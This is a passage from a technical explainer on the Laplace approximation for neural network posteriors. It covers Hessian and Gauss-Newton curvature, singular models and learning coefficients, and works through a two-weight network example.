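# The standard Laplace approximation for neural network posteriors and its neglect of loss-landscape geometry

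## Background: a distribution over networks instead of one network

The Laplace approximation turns one trained neural network into a probability distribution over many networks. It centers a Gaussian, the many-dimensional form of the bell curve, on the trained weights and sets its width from the second derivatives of the training loss there. A user can then draw several sets of weights from the Gaussian, run the network with each, and compare the answers. The more closely they agree, the more dependable the prediction is likely to be. The method needs little extra computation because it starts from a network that is already trained. Its main weakness is that well-fitting weights form long, bent regions, whereas a Gaussian has straight axes, so much of the Gaussian can fall on networks that fit the training data badly.

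### From training loss to posterior

A neural network is a function f(θ, x). The input x might be an image or the positions of some atoms, and θ is the vector of weights, or parameters: the K numbers that training adjusts. K runs from thousands in small experiments to billions in large language models. A network with K = 2 is enough to show most of what matters here, and a reader can check it by hand:

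f(θ, x) = θ₁θ₂x

This is a chain of two layers with one weight each and no nonlinearity between them.

For each input, a network with parameters θ defines a probability distribution over possible answers, given by class probabilities in classification and by a Gaussian with noise variance σ² around the network's output in regression. The likelihood of θ is the probability of the training answers under these distributions. Its negative logarithm measures how badly θ fits the data. This is the usual training loss, cross-entropy for classification and, up to scale, squared error for regression.

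Most practitioners add weight decay, a penalty ½α‖θ‖² on large weights. This too is a negative logarithm, as Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, set out. It corresponds to a Gaussian prior, a distribution over weights chosen before seeing any data, with mean zero and variance 1/α for each weight. The number α is the prior precision. Adding the two terms, and dropping constants, gives the regularized loss:

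L(θ) = −Σₙ log p(yₙ | f(θ, xₙ)) + ½α‖θ‖²

Bayes' theorem multiplies the likelihood by the prior and rescales the product so that it integrates to one. The result is the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data D:

p(θ | D) = exp(−L(θ)) / Z, with Z = ∫ exp(−L(θ)) dθ

A lower loss therefore means a higher posterior density. The weights θ* with the lowest loss are the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Ordinary training with weight decay is meant to find θ*, though in practice it stops nearby.

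Suppose the two-weight network has a single training example, x = 1 with y = 1.01, and set σ² = 0.01 and α = 1. (The odd target makes the minimum fall on round numbers.) The loss is then

L(θ) = 50(θ₁θ₂ − 1.01)² + ½(θ₁² + θ₂²)

The loss has its minimum, 1.005, at θ* = (1, 1) and at the mirror image (−1, −1). At (2, ½) the loss is 2.13, so the posterior density there is about a third of its peak. At (1.5, 1.5), which is closer to θ*, the loss is 79.13 and the density is lower than the peak by a factor of about e⁷⁸, so distance from θ* is evidently a poor guide to how plausible a set of weights is.

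Z cancels when one density is divided by another, so those comparisons didn't need it, but averages over the posterior require either Z or a way to avoid computing it. With two weights, a computer can evaluate the loss on a grid of 100 values per weight and add up 10,000 numbers. With ten weights the same grid has 10²⁰ points, and for a real network each point would require a pass over the whole training set. *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main alternatives. Markov chain Monte Carlo moves through weight space so that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It is exact in principle but takes a great deal of computation for large networks. Variational inference searches a simple family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior. The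 Laplace approximation requires no search beyond ordinary training. It replaces L(θ) near θ* with a quadratic function, for which the integral has a known formula.

### Averaging predictions over weights

People who use a model seldom care about its weights. They care about the answer for a new input x₊, and for this Bayesian statistics prescribes the posterior predictive, an average of the predictions of all networks weighted by their posterior probability:

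p(y | x₊, D) = ∫ p(y | f(θ, x₊)) p(θ | D) dθ

The standard way to estimate the posterior predictive distribution is to draw S sets of weights from the posterior, or from an approximation to it, and average the S predicted distributions.

The main reason to use a distribution over networks is that a single network can be overconfident on inputs unlike its training data. A classifier trained on cats and dogs, for example, can give probabilities close to 0 or 1 for a photograph of a bicycle. Training the network to output its own error bar helps near the training data, but far from that data the error bar is also an extrapolation. Averaging over weights instead derives uncertainty from the disagreement among networks that all fit the training data.

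In the two-weight network, for example, the product θ₁θ₂ is about 1 under the posterior, give or take 0.1. The output is that product times x, so networks drawn from the posterior differ by about 0.1 at x = 1, where the data point lies, and by about 1 at x = 10. The MAP network alone outputs 10 at x = 10, with the same noise level of 0.1 as everywhere else.

In classification, averaging pulls extreme probabilities toward the middle. If half the sampled networks give a class 98% and the other half give it 30%, the averaged prediction is 64%. MacKay (1992), in *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks*, called this "moderation" of the most probable classifier's outputs and found that it improved performance. All of this assumes that the sampled networks fit the data. Samples from a Laplace approximation may not, and Daxberger and colleagues acknowledge that the plain sampling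 average can then perform poorly.

### Gaussians in many dimensions

A Gaussian over K weights has a mean μ, which is a point in weight space, and a covariance Σ, which is a K × K matrix. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of the individual weights. The off-diagonal entries record how pairs of weights vary together. The inverse matrix P = Σ⁻¹ is the precision, and the density is proportional to

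exp(−½(θ − μ)ᵀP(θ − μ))

Points of equal density form an ellipse in two dimensions and an ellipsoid in more. Its principal axes lie along the eigenvectors of the precision matrix P, the directions that P stretches or shrinks without turning. Along an axis with eigenvalue λ, the Gaussian has standard deviation 1/√λ, so higher precision means a narrower Gaussian.

For example, the precision matrix P with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) has eigenvalue 9 along the direction (1, 1) and eigenvalue 1 along (1, −1). The Gaussian therefore has standard deviation 1/3 in the first direction and 1 in the second, so its contours are tilted ellipses three times as long as they are wide. Each weight has marginal variance 5/9, but fixing the other weight reduces this to 1/5, the reciprocal of the diagonal entry of P. The size of this reduction reflects how much a change in one weight can be offset by a change in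 the other.

To draw a sample, a program starts at the mean and moves in a straight line along each principal axis. The amount it moves along each axis is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution and multiplied by 1/√λ. With many weights, these small moves add up to a large distance, which two-dimensional pictures don't show. In a network with a million weights, a standard deviation of only 0.01 in every direction puts a typical sample at distance √(1,000,000 × 0.01²) = 10 from the mean. Almost no sample lands near the mean, even though the density is highest there.

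### Four measures of a probabilistic prediction

Experiments on these methods report accuracy and some of the following scores. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average over test data of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted class probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others), summed over classes and averaged over examples. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

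Lower is better for the first three. ECE needs the most careful interpretation, because a classifier that gives 10% to each of ten equally common classes, whatever the input, is right 10% of the time and so has an ECE of zero. Its NLL is log 10, about 2.30, and its Brier score is 0.90. A ten-class method with an NLL and Brier score near these values has learned almost nothing, or has lost what the trained network had learned.

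### Origins and present uses

Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced the technique in 1774 to approximate integrals of exponentials. His memoir was also the first widely read presentation of inverse probability, the inference of causes from their observed effects, according to *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability* (Stigler, 1986). MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, brought Bayesian inference to neural networks, with error bars on weights and outputs and a way of choosing the strength of weight decay. The method fell out of favor as networks grew, because the matrix of second derivatives has K² entries for a network with K weights. It revived in 2018, when Hippolyt Ritter and colleagues used a compact approximation to that matrix, according to *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022). In 2021, Daxberger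 and colleagues released `laplace`, a software library for the PyTorch framework, and argued that the method's reputation for being computationally demanding, difficult and inferior was undeserved. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) describes a "flurry of research" that followed, and *laplax* (2025) offers a similar package for JAX, another framework. By default, `laplace` treats only the weights of the network's last layer as uncertain and keeps the rest fixed.

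One current use is in simulating materials. Chemists train networks as interatomic potentials, which predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on them far faster than a quantum-mechanical calculation can. Such a network may produce unphysical results on arrangements unlike its training data, and a long simulation can easily reach such arrangements. A usable error bar shows when to stop, run the quantum-mechanical calculation and add the result to the training set. Willow, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing*, compared the Laplace approximation for this purpose with three other methods. Deep ensembles train several networks independently and pool their predictions. Stochastic weight averaging Gaussian (SWAG) fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through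 in its late stages. Improved variational online Newton (IVON) learns a Gaussian during training by variational inference.

A second use is learning from human preferences. To tune a language model, companies ask people which of two answers to a question is better and train a reward model, a network that scores answers, to predict the choices. Comparisons cost money, so it helps to ask about the pairs that would teach the model most. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, fit a Laplace approximation to the reward model's last layer, about 512 weights, and use it to choose which pairs to ask about. For each question, they draw a leading answer according to the sampled rewards. They then score possible rivals by how strong each one looks and how uncertain the outcome of the comparison is under the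 Gaussian.

They tested the scheme on the Rosenbrock function, a standard optimization problem whose minimum lies in a narrow, curved valley. In two dimensions, its final error was 44% lower than that of preferential Bayesian optimization, an older method that models preferences with a Gaussian process instead of a network. That improvement combines the benefit of the Laplace approximation with the benefit of using a network. Their other test better isolates the effect of uncertainty. Over 38 runs, they varied the weight given to a rival's strength and to its uncertainty. An even mix reached the optimum with the fewest questions, ahead of choosing rivals by strength alone, so the Gaussian's estimate of uncertainty was useful. The conditions were easy, however, because the reward is a linear function of the last layer's weights. With a Gaussian over all of a network's weights, the reward again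 depends on products such as θ₁θ₂.

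## Fitting the Gaussian at a minimum

The Laplace approximation replaces the loss L with a quadratic function that has the same value, gradient and second derivatives at θ*. This gives both a Gaussian to sample from and an estimate of Z.

### From a quadratic loss to a Gaussian

Write δ = θ − θ* for the displacement from the trained weights. Taylor's theorem approximates a smooth function near a point by a polynomial in the displacement. Stopping at second order gives

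L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ

The gradient g is the vector of first derivatives of L at θ*, and the Hessian H is the K × K matrix of second derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j changes.

At a minimum the loss has no slope in any direction, so g = 0 and the middle term vanishes. The posterior is proportional to exp(−L(θ)), so the next step is to exponentiate:

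exp(−L(θ)) ≈ exp(−L(θ*)) × exp(−½δᵀHδ)

The first factor is a constant. The second is the density of a Gaussian with mean θ* and precision H, apart from its scale, so

p(θ | D) ≈ N(θ*, Σ), with Σ = H⁻¹

*Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks* (Bergamin, Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) gives this derivation for networks. Because H is the precision, the Gaussian is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide in directions where it hardly rises.

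Training stops near the minimum, so a small gradient g remains, and the quadratic function has its lowest point at θ* − H⁻¹g instead of θ*. A gradient component of 0.1 moves that point by 0.0005 along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 200, but by 0.05 along one with eigenvalue 2. Practitioners generally treat g as zero and center the Gaussian on the trained weights θ*.

Estimating Z takes one more line. The integral of exp(−½δᵀHδ) splits into one-dimensional Gaussian integrals, one for each eigenvector of H, and each equals √(2π/λ), where λ is the eigenvalue. Their product is (2π)^(K/2) det(H)^(−1/2), so

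Z ≈ exp(−L(θ*)) (2π)^(K/2) det(Σ)^(1/2)

Multiplying Z by the constants that L leaves out gives the evidence, or marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training data under the model, averaged over the prior. Statisticians use the evidence to compare models, and users of the Laplace approximation often choose the prior precision α by maximizing it. In the formula, the evidence increases as the loss at θ* falls and as the Gaussian around θ* widens. If a model fits the data only when its weights take very precise values, det(Σ) is small, which lowers the evidence.

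### The two-weight network

The loss 50(θ₁θ₂ − 1.01)² + ½(θ₁² + θ₂²) came from one observation with noise variance 0.01. One hundred observations at x = 1 or x = −1, with noise variance 1, give the same loss up to a constant if the products xₙyₙ average 1.01. This version is more useful because the number of observations, n, can grow. With n observations, the data term is (n/2)(θ₁θ₂ − 1.01)².

For n = 100 the derivatives are

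∂L/∂θ₁ = 100(θ₁θ₂ − 1.01)θ₂ + θ₁

∂²L/∂θ₁² = 100θ₂² + 1

∂²L/∂θ₁∂θ₂ = 100(2θ₁θ₂ − 1.01)

and the same with the two weights exchanged. At (1, 1) the first derivative is −1 + 1 = 0, as it should be. The Hessian there has rows (101, 99) and (99, 101). Its eigenvalues are 200 along (1, 1) and 2 along (1, −1), so the Gaussian has variance 0.005 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second. The standard deviations are 0.07 and 0.71, which makes the Gaussian ten times as long as it is wide. Each weight taken alone has a standard deviation of 0.5, but fixing one of them cuts the other's to 0.1.

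The data barely constrain the long direction, (1, −1). Moving along it raises one weight and lowers the other, which leaves their product nearly unchanged, and the observations depend only on the product. Half of the eigenvalue of 2 comes from the prior, and the other half comes from the gap of 0.01 between the product and its target. That gap exists only because the prior pulls the weights toward zero. More data would shrink it in proportion, so the eigenvalue would stay at 2.

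The determinant of H is 400, so the estimate of Z is e^(−1.005) × 2π/20 = 0.115. Exact integration gives 0.211. Most of the difference comes from omitting the mirror-image minimum at (−1, −1), which has an identical Gaussian. Counting both Gaussians gives 0.230, which is 9% too high.

### What the derivation assumes

A zero gradient does not guarantee that θ* is a minimum. In the two-weight network, the gradient is also zero at (0, 0), where the Hessian has eigenvalues 102 and −100. At that point the formula would give a variance of −0.01 along (1, 1), which is meaningless. The loss falls in that direction, so the fitted function grows without limit instead of forming a Gaussian.

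Even at a minimum, the Gaussian fit requires the Hessian to be positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are above zero. An eigenvalue of zero would make the Gaussian infinitely wide in the corresponding direction. Bergamin and colleagues note that network Hessians generally fail this condition, and *Walking on the Fiber* (2025) lists the failure among the method's main limits and warns that the usual repairs can introduce biases. A Gaussian prior helps because it adds α to every eigenvalue. Practitioners also replace the Hessian with a matrix that cannot have negative eigenvalues.

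The condition that matters most for the shape of the posterior concerns the terms that the Taylor expansion drops. They have to be small wherever the Gaussian puts its probability, and Taylor's theorem promises only that they are small close enough to θ*. The two-weight loss is simple enough to write out in full. If u is the distance from (1, 1) along the direction (1, 1) and v the distance along (1, −1), then

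L = 1.005 + v² + 50(√2u + ½(u² − v²))²

The Laplace approximation keeps 100u² + v² and drops the rest. At one standard deviation along the valley (u = 0, v = 0.71), the terms it keeps contribute 0.5 to the loss, while the dropped term 12.5v⁴ contributes 3.1. A typical sample from the Gaussian therefore falls outside the region where the quadratic is accurate.

Katsevich (2023) states the premises formally in *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions*. The loss must have a single global minimum, with four continuous derivatives near it and a positive definite Hessian there. Farther out, the loss must grow at least linearly with distance, so that no distant region can hold much of the posterior. The two-weight network violates the first condition, so a Gaussian at (1, 1) misses the half of the posterior around (−1, −1). This error does not harm predictions, because the mirror-image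 weights compute the same function.

When the conditions hold, the largest part of the error comes from the third derivatives at θ*, which measure how lopsided the loss is. Katsevich uses them to correct the Gaussian. The corrected mean is

θ* − ½H⁻¹t, where tᵢ = Σⱼₖ (∂³L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ∂θₖ) Σⱼₖ

(The first Σ is a sum over j and k, and the last is the covariance matrix.) In the two-weight network, the correction moves the mean of each weight from 1.00 to 1.12. The exact mean within the quadrant where both weights are positive is 1.09, so the correction removes most of the error, although the network does not meet the theory's conditions.

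### How much data the Gaussian needs

More data should make the quadratic approximation more accurate. The data term of the loss is a sum over n observations, so its second derivatives grow in proportion to n and the Gaussian's width shrinks like 1/√n. At that distance from the minimum, the cubic term in the Taylor expansion has size n × (1/√n)³ = 1/√n, which goes to zero, and the quartic term shrinks faster.

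The Bernstein–von Mises theorem makes this argument rigorous. As n grows, the total variation distance between the posterior and a Gaussian (the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event) goes to zero. According to *A deterministic and computable Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2019), Laplace already had the idea, Bernstein and von Mises formulated it in 1911 and 1931, and Doob gave the first rigorous proof in 1949. The theorem also links Bayesian and classical statistics, because in the limit a region that holds 95% of the posterior contains the true parameters in 95% of repeated experiments.

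Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, list the usual conditions: the model family contains the true distribution, the likelihood is smooth, the prior does not rule out the true parameters, and the parameters are identifiable, meaning that no two settings of them define the same distribution. The 2019 work drops the first condition but still requires the posterior to concentrate around a single point. Yu, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Riemannian Laplace Approximation with the Fisher Metric*, also make identifiability a condition for the Laplace approximation to be exact in the limit, and consider the approximation often too crude for finite data.

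With many parameters, n has to be large relative to K. A typical draw from the Gaussian lies about √(K/n) from its center. At that distance, the cubic term in the worst direction has size n × (K/n)^(3/2), or √(K³/n), which is small only if n is much larger than K³, as earlier proofs required. But random draws rarely point in the worst direction, and Katsevich (2023) proved in *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem* that n much larger than K² is enough for generalized linear models, which include logistic regression. For a convex loss with a single minimum, the error is at most about δ₃K/√(2n), where δ₃ measures how quickly the Hessian changes near the minimum. In other work, Katsevich showed that the error in one logistic regression model is at least a constant times K/√n, so the K² requirement cannot be relaxed in general.

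By this count, 50,000 training images would support a Gaussian over far fewer than 224 weights. The count is pessimistic when the loss is close to quadratic, because δ₃ is then close to zero. In linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the loss is exactly quadratic, so the Laplace approximation is exact for any n. For intermediate cases, *How good is your Laplace approximation of the Bayesian posterior?* (2022) derives error bounds computable from a finite sample. These results give little reason to trust the approximation for a network with a million weights, where it has a more basic problem than too little data.

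### Singular models

The two-weight network is not identifiable, because every pair of weights with the product 1.01 gives the same predictions. The data term of the loss is therefore lowest along an entire curve. Statisticians call a model regular if its parameters are identifiable and its Fisher information matrix, the average curvature that one observation adds to the loss, is positive definite. Otherwise it is singular. For the two-weight network, this matrix has rows (θ₂², θ₁θ₂) and (θ₁θ₂, θ₁²). Its determinant is zero at every point, so no number of observations can constrain both weights.

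As n grows from 100 to a million, the posterior standard deviation of the product θ₁θ₂ falls from 0.1 to 0.001, so the network's function becomes almost certain, but the weights remain uncertain. Their variance along (1, −1) in the exact posterior (again with both weights positive) stays at 0.43, because only the prior determines where on the curve they lie. The Laplace approximation gives 0.5 at every n. The dropped term, which is nv⁴/8 for general n, grows ten-thousandfold at v = 0.71. Extra data therefore makes the Gaussian a worse description of the posterior, whereas the Bernstein–von Mises theorem implies that it becomes a better one for regular models.

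*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) shows that the same defect affects networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. The Fisher information matrix of such a network is singular at every nontrivial setting of the weights. One reason is that doubling the weights into a ReLU and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged, much like the trade between θ₁ and θ₂. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) points out that networks with more weights than training outputs also have flat directions because different functions can agree on every training input.

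In *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, Edeling and Coveney (2026) observed how sample size affected a Laplace approximation for a network with 2,701 weights. They trained the network on noisy values of a sum of two sine waves and restricted the approximation to the directions that the data constrain most. They added directions one by one until the 90% intervals contained at least 90% of held-out points. This took 31 directions with 50 training points and 43 with 1,000. The larger dataset gave clearly worse average predictions and intervals, because the added directions were flatter and samples along them distorted the network's output.

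To fix this, they divided the loss by the number of observations, n, and multiplied it by a constant that does not depend on n. With this scaling, two directions were enough, and the results hardly changed between the two dataset sizes. However, the resulting distribution is no longer the Bayesian posterior and does not narrow as data accumulate.

### What the flat directions do to the evidence

Singular models also break the most common shortcut for the evidence. If all K eigenvalues of H grow in proportion to n, then ½ log det(H) grows like (K/2) log n. Dropping everything that doesn't grow with n leaves the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Schwarz introduced in 1978:

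−log evidence ≈ −log(likelihood at the best fit) + (K/2) log n

The last term penalizes complexity. For a network with millions of weights, the penalty is so large that a statistician who took it at face value would almost never choose such a network. Murfet and colleagues object that the derivation assumes a regular model.

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, sets out the replacement, from theory that Watanabe had developed since 1999. Under conditions that allow singular models, the penalty is

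κ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a random term that stays bounded as n grows. The number κ is the learning coefficient, which most authors write as λ, and the whole number m ≥ 1 is its multiplicity. In a regular model κ = K/2 and m = 1, which gives back the BIC. In a singular model that contains the true distribution, κ is at most K/2 and often much smaller.

Let V(ε) be the prior probability of weights whose expected loss per observation is within ε of the minimum. If V(ε) shrinks like ε^κ as ε approaches zero, then κ is the learning coefficient. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes a local version, which restricts V to a ball around one minimum and does not change under smooth changes of coordinates. A dataset of n observations rules out most weights whose expected loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n, so the evidence is roughly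 the best likelihood times V(1/n), and −log V(1/n) grows like κ log n.

With two identifiable weights, the good region is an ellipse whose width and length both shrink in proportion to √ε, so its area is proportional to ε and κ = 1. In the two-weight network, the good region is a band along the curve θ₁θ₂ = 1.01. Only the band's width shrinks, so its area is proportional to √ε and κ = ½. The correct penalty is therefore ½ log n, but the BIC uses log n. With a million observations, these penalties are 6.9 and 13.8, so the BIC understates the evidence by a factor of about 1,000.

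The full Laplace formula avoids this mistake because it uses the actual eigenvalues of H, which are approximately 2n and 2, so its penalty also grows as ½ log n. It gets the exponent right because the good weights form a smooth curve and the prior supplies some curvature along it. However, the 9% error in Z persists as n grows.

The full formula fails badly when the good weights do not form a smooth curve. Suppose the products xₙyₙ average 0 instead of 1.01. The weights that best fit the data are now those with θ₁θ₂ = 0, which form two lines that cross at the origin. The loss is (n/2)θ₁²θ₂² + ½(θ₁² + θ₂²). Its only minimum is at the origin, where the Hessian is the identity matrix for every n. The Laplace approximation therefore returns the prior and estimates Z as 2π, however large n is. Here κ = ½ and m = 2, so the true penalty is ½ log n − log log n. The table compares exact values of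 Z with the Laplace estimate, which counts both minima when the average is 1.01.

| Observations n | Average 1.01: exact Z | Average 1.01: Laplace | Average 0: exact Z | Average 0: Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.211 | 0.230 | 1.53 | 6.28 |
| 10,000 | 0.0208 | 0.0228 | 0.269 | 6.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00208 | 0.00228 | 0.0384 | 6.28 |

### Learning coefficients of larger networks

Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, extends this kind of calculation to networks whose activation function is a power of its input. If the weights that produce the true function have no flat directions beyond those due to the architecture's symmetries, then κ is half the number of weights minus half the number of independent symmetries. For the two-weight network b·aʳ·xʳ with r ≥ 2, this gives κ = ½ when the true function is nonzero. When it is zero, κ drops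 to 1/(2r), or 1/6 for a cubic activation.

In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026), Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara give an algorithm that finds κ exactly for two-parameter models whose expected loss is equivalent to a polynomial. They applied it to power-activation networks that reuse the same weights in each layer and found that adding layers can lower κ, so a deeper network can be effectively simpler. For larger models, exact values are known only for special families such as deep linear networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) bounds κ from above for three-layer networks with analytic activation functions. Otherwise, researchers estimate κ by sampling weights near a minimum, but Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues caution that the usual sampler is not guaranteed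 to converge.

In an early study, Murfet and colleagues sampled the posterior of a ReLU network with 21 weights and five hidden neurons, trained on data from networks with three, four or five active neurons. They estimated κ at 0.53 to 0.56, against 10.5 for a regular model of the same size. Those estimates are almost certainly too low, because every independent direction with a positive second derivative adds at least ½ to κ. With five active neurons, the output responds separately to the constant term and to each neuron's output weight, so there are six such directions and κ is at least 3. Murfet and colleagues' own count of the directions that leave the function unchanged puts κ at 8 or less. A value between 3 and 8 still means the BIC penalizes the model too heavily, but by much less than the published estimates imply.

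They also tested the Laplace approximation on small networks whose last two layers held 18 weights. They measured how prediction error changed as data grew and summarized it as a slope, where smaller is better. The trained network alone had slopes of 1.4 to 10.7, and Markov chain Monte Carlo over the last two layers had slopes of 0.8 to 9.7. The Laplace approximation over the same two layers had infinite error. Singularity may not be the only cause, because the Laplace approximation over the last layer alone also did very badly, with slopes of 1,121 to 2,155. With squared error, the loss is exactly quadratic in the last layer's weights, so a Gaussian has the right shape there. Something else must have gone wrong, perhaps eigenvalues close to zero that the prior was too weak to raise, and the same fault may explain part of the two-layer result.

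## Which curvature matrix is used in practice

Almost nobody who fits a Laplace approximation to a neural network uses the exact Hessian H. For most networks it is too large to store, and it often has negative eigenvalues. Practitioners use a substitute with no negative eigenvalues, then simplify it until it fits in memory. Both steps change the width of the Gaussian in some directions, and therefore which networks a user draws from it.

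### Size and negative eigenvalues

A small network that classifies 28 × 28-pixel images of digits with 55 hidden neurons has about 44,000 weights, so its Hessian has 1.9 billion entries and fills 7.7 GB in single precision. Inverting it takes tens of trillions of arithmetic operations. The Hessian of a network with a million weights would fill 4 TB.

The exact eigenvalues of the Hessian can be computed for very small networks. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, did this for classifiers trained with plain gradient descent. One series of networks, with 18 to 434 weights, learned to separate two clusters of points. At every size, two eigenvalues were much larger than the rest, and the extra weights only added eigenvalues at or near zero. Some small negative eigenvalues remained when training stopped.

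Later measurements on larger networks gave similar results. *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type* (Gabdullin, 2025) reports mainly positive eigenvalues across many optimizers and datasets, and traces the exceptions to outside manipulation of the gradient. In *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (2026), the smallest eigenvalue at the end of training was close to zero in most runs, but one method that steers training toward flat minima left a long tail of negative eigenvalues. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) attributes the cluster near zero and the few outliers to a nearby, highly symmetric configuration whose Hessian has many repeated eigenvalues. Moving away from that configuration breaks the symmetry and splits the repeated eigenvalues.

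A small negative eigenvalue in the data term's Hessian can greatly change the covariance, because the covariance is the inverse of the sum of that Hessian and the prior precision α. With α = 1, an eigenvalue of −0.9 gives a total precision of 0.1 and a variance of 10 in that direction. An eigenvalue of −1.1 gives a negative precision, so the Gaussian is undefined. By comparison, an error of 1 in an eigenvalue of 200 changes the variance by only about half a percent.

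The Hessian can have a negative eigenvalue even if the network is not badly trained. If training of the two-weight network with n = 100 stops at (1.02, 1.02), the loss is only 0.08 above its minimum, but the Hessian's eigenvalue along (1, −1) is −2.04, even with the prior included.

### The generalized Gauss-Newton matrix

The chain rule splits the Hessian of the regularized loss into three parts:

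H = Σₙ JₙᵀΛₙJₙ + Σₙ Σⱼ rₙⱼ ∇²fⱼ(θ*, xₙ) + αI

Jₙ is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the network's outputs on example n, with one row per output and one column per weight. Λₙ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. For squared error with noise variance σ², it is the identity matrix divided by σ², and for a classifier with class probabilities p, it is diag(p) − ppᵀ. rₙⱼ is the derivative of the loss with respect to output j. In classification this is the residual, which is the predicted probability of class j minus 1 if j is the true class, and the predicted probability itself otherwise.

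The generalized Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN) is the first sum alone:

G = Σₙ JₙᵀΛₙJₙ

The usual Laplace covariance is then (G + αI)⁻¹. Computing G requires no second derivatives of the network. G also has no negative eigenvalues, because vᵀGv is a sum of nonnegative terms (Jₙv)ᵀΛₙ(Jₙv) for any direction v. The terms are nonnegative because both losses are convex in the outputs.

*Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025), a tutorial, shows that the same matrix results from taking the Hessian after replacing the network with its first-order expansion. It compares G with H on the Rosenbrock function, here with steepness 10:

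(1 − x₁)² + 10(x₂ − x₁²)²

The Hessian and the GGN are equal on the valley floor, where x₂ = x₁². At (0, 1), which is off the floor, the second derivative with respect to x₁ is −38, while the corresponding GGN entry is 2.

The usual defense of the GGN is that the dropped sum is small when the residuals are small. Edeling and Coveney repeat this argument but add that residuals of exactly zero would be a sign of overfitting. In the two-weight network, small residuals are not enough to make the GGN accurate. At (1, 1) the network's slope misses its target by 0.01, and over 100 observations the dropped sum is the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0). The GGN plus the prior has rows (101, 100) and (100, 101). Its eigenvalues are 201 and 1, while those of the exact Hessian are 200 and 2.

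The error is 0.5% in the steep direction and 50% in the flat direction, (1, −1), so the variance along the flat direction doubles from 0.5 to 1. More data doesn't help, because neither variance depends on n.

Each training example can add at most as many nonzero eigenvalues to G as the network has outputs. If the network has more weights than training examples times outputs, G maps some directions in weight space, called kernel directions, to zero. The variance along these directions comes entirely from the prior.

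### The Fisher information matrix

Papers often call the GGN the Fisher information matrix. For a network, the Fisher is the average Hessian of the negative log-likelihood when the labels are drawn from the network's own predicted distribution instead of the dataset. The tutorial shows that the two matrices coincide because, with labels drawn this way, the residuals average to zero, so the second sum in H vanishes and only the GGN remains.

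Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, state the general condition: the loss must be the negative log-probability of an exponential family whose natural parameters are the network's outputs. Squared error and softmax cross-entropy both qualify. (The Fisher is usually an average over examples and the GGN here is a sum, so they differ by a factor of n.)

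For a small weight change δ, the Fisher matrix F gives a quadratic form ½δᵀFδ that approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's predicted distributions before and after the change. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. A small step along a flat direction of the GGN therefore barely changes the predictions on the training inputs.

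Some software uses the empirical Fisher, which averages the outer products of gradients computed with the dataset's labels. *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2023) warns that it can behave very differently from the true Fisher in optimization. In the first version of the two-weight example, with one observation and noise variance 0.01, the gradient of the data term at (1, 1) is (−1, −1), so every entry of the empirical Fisher is 1, while every entry of the true Fisher is 100. The gradient is small because the network fits its one observation closely, so the empirical Fisher makes a well-determined slope look uncertain.

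### Cheaper versions

The GGN is as large as the Hessian, so it has to be simplified too. The table gives the storage for the digit classifier above.

| Version | Numbers stored | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Full GGN | 1.9 billion | Nothing dropped |
| Diagonal | 44,000 | All correlations between weights lost |
| Kronecker-factored | 0.6 million | Correlations between layers lost |
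| Low-rank, 100 directions | 4.4 million | Zero variance, or the prior's |
| Last layer only | 0.3 million | Zero variance |
| Subnetwork of 1,000 weights | 1 million | Zero variance |

The diagonal version keeps one curvature per weight and gives weight i the variance 1/(Gᵢᵢ + α).

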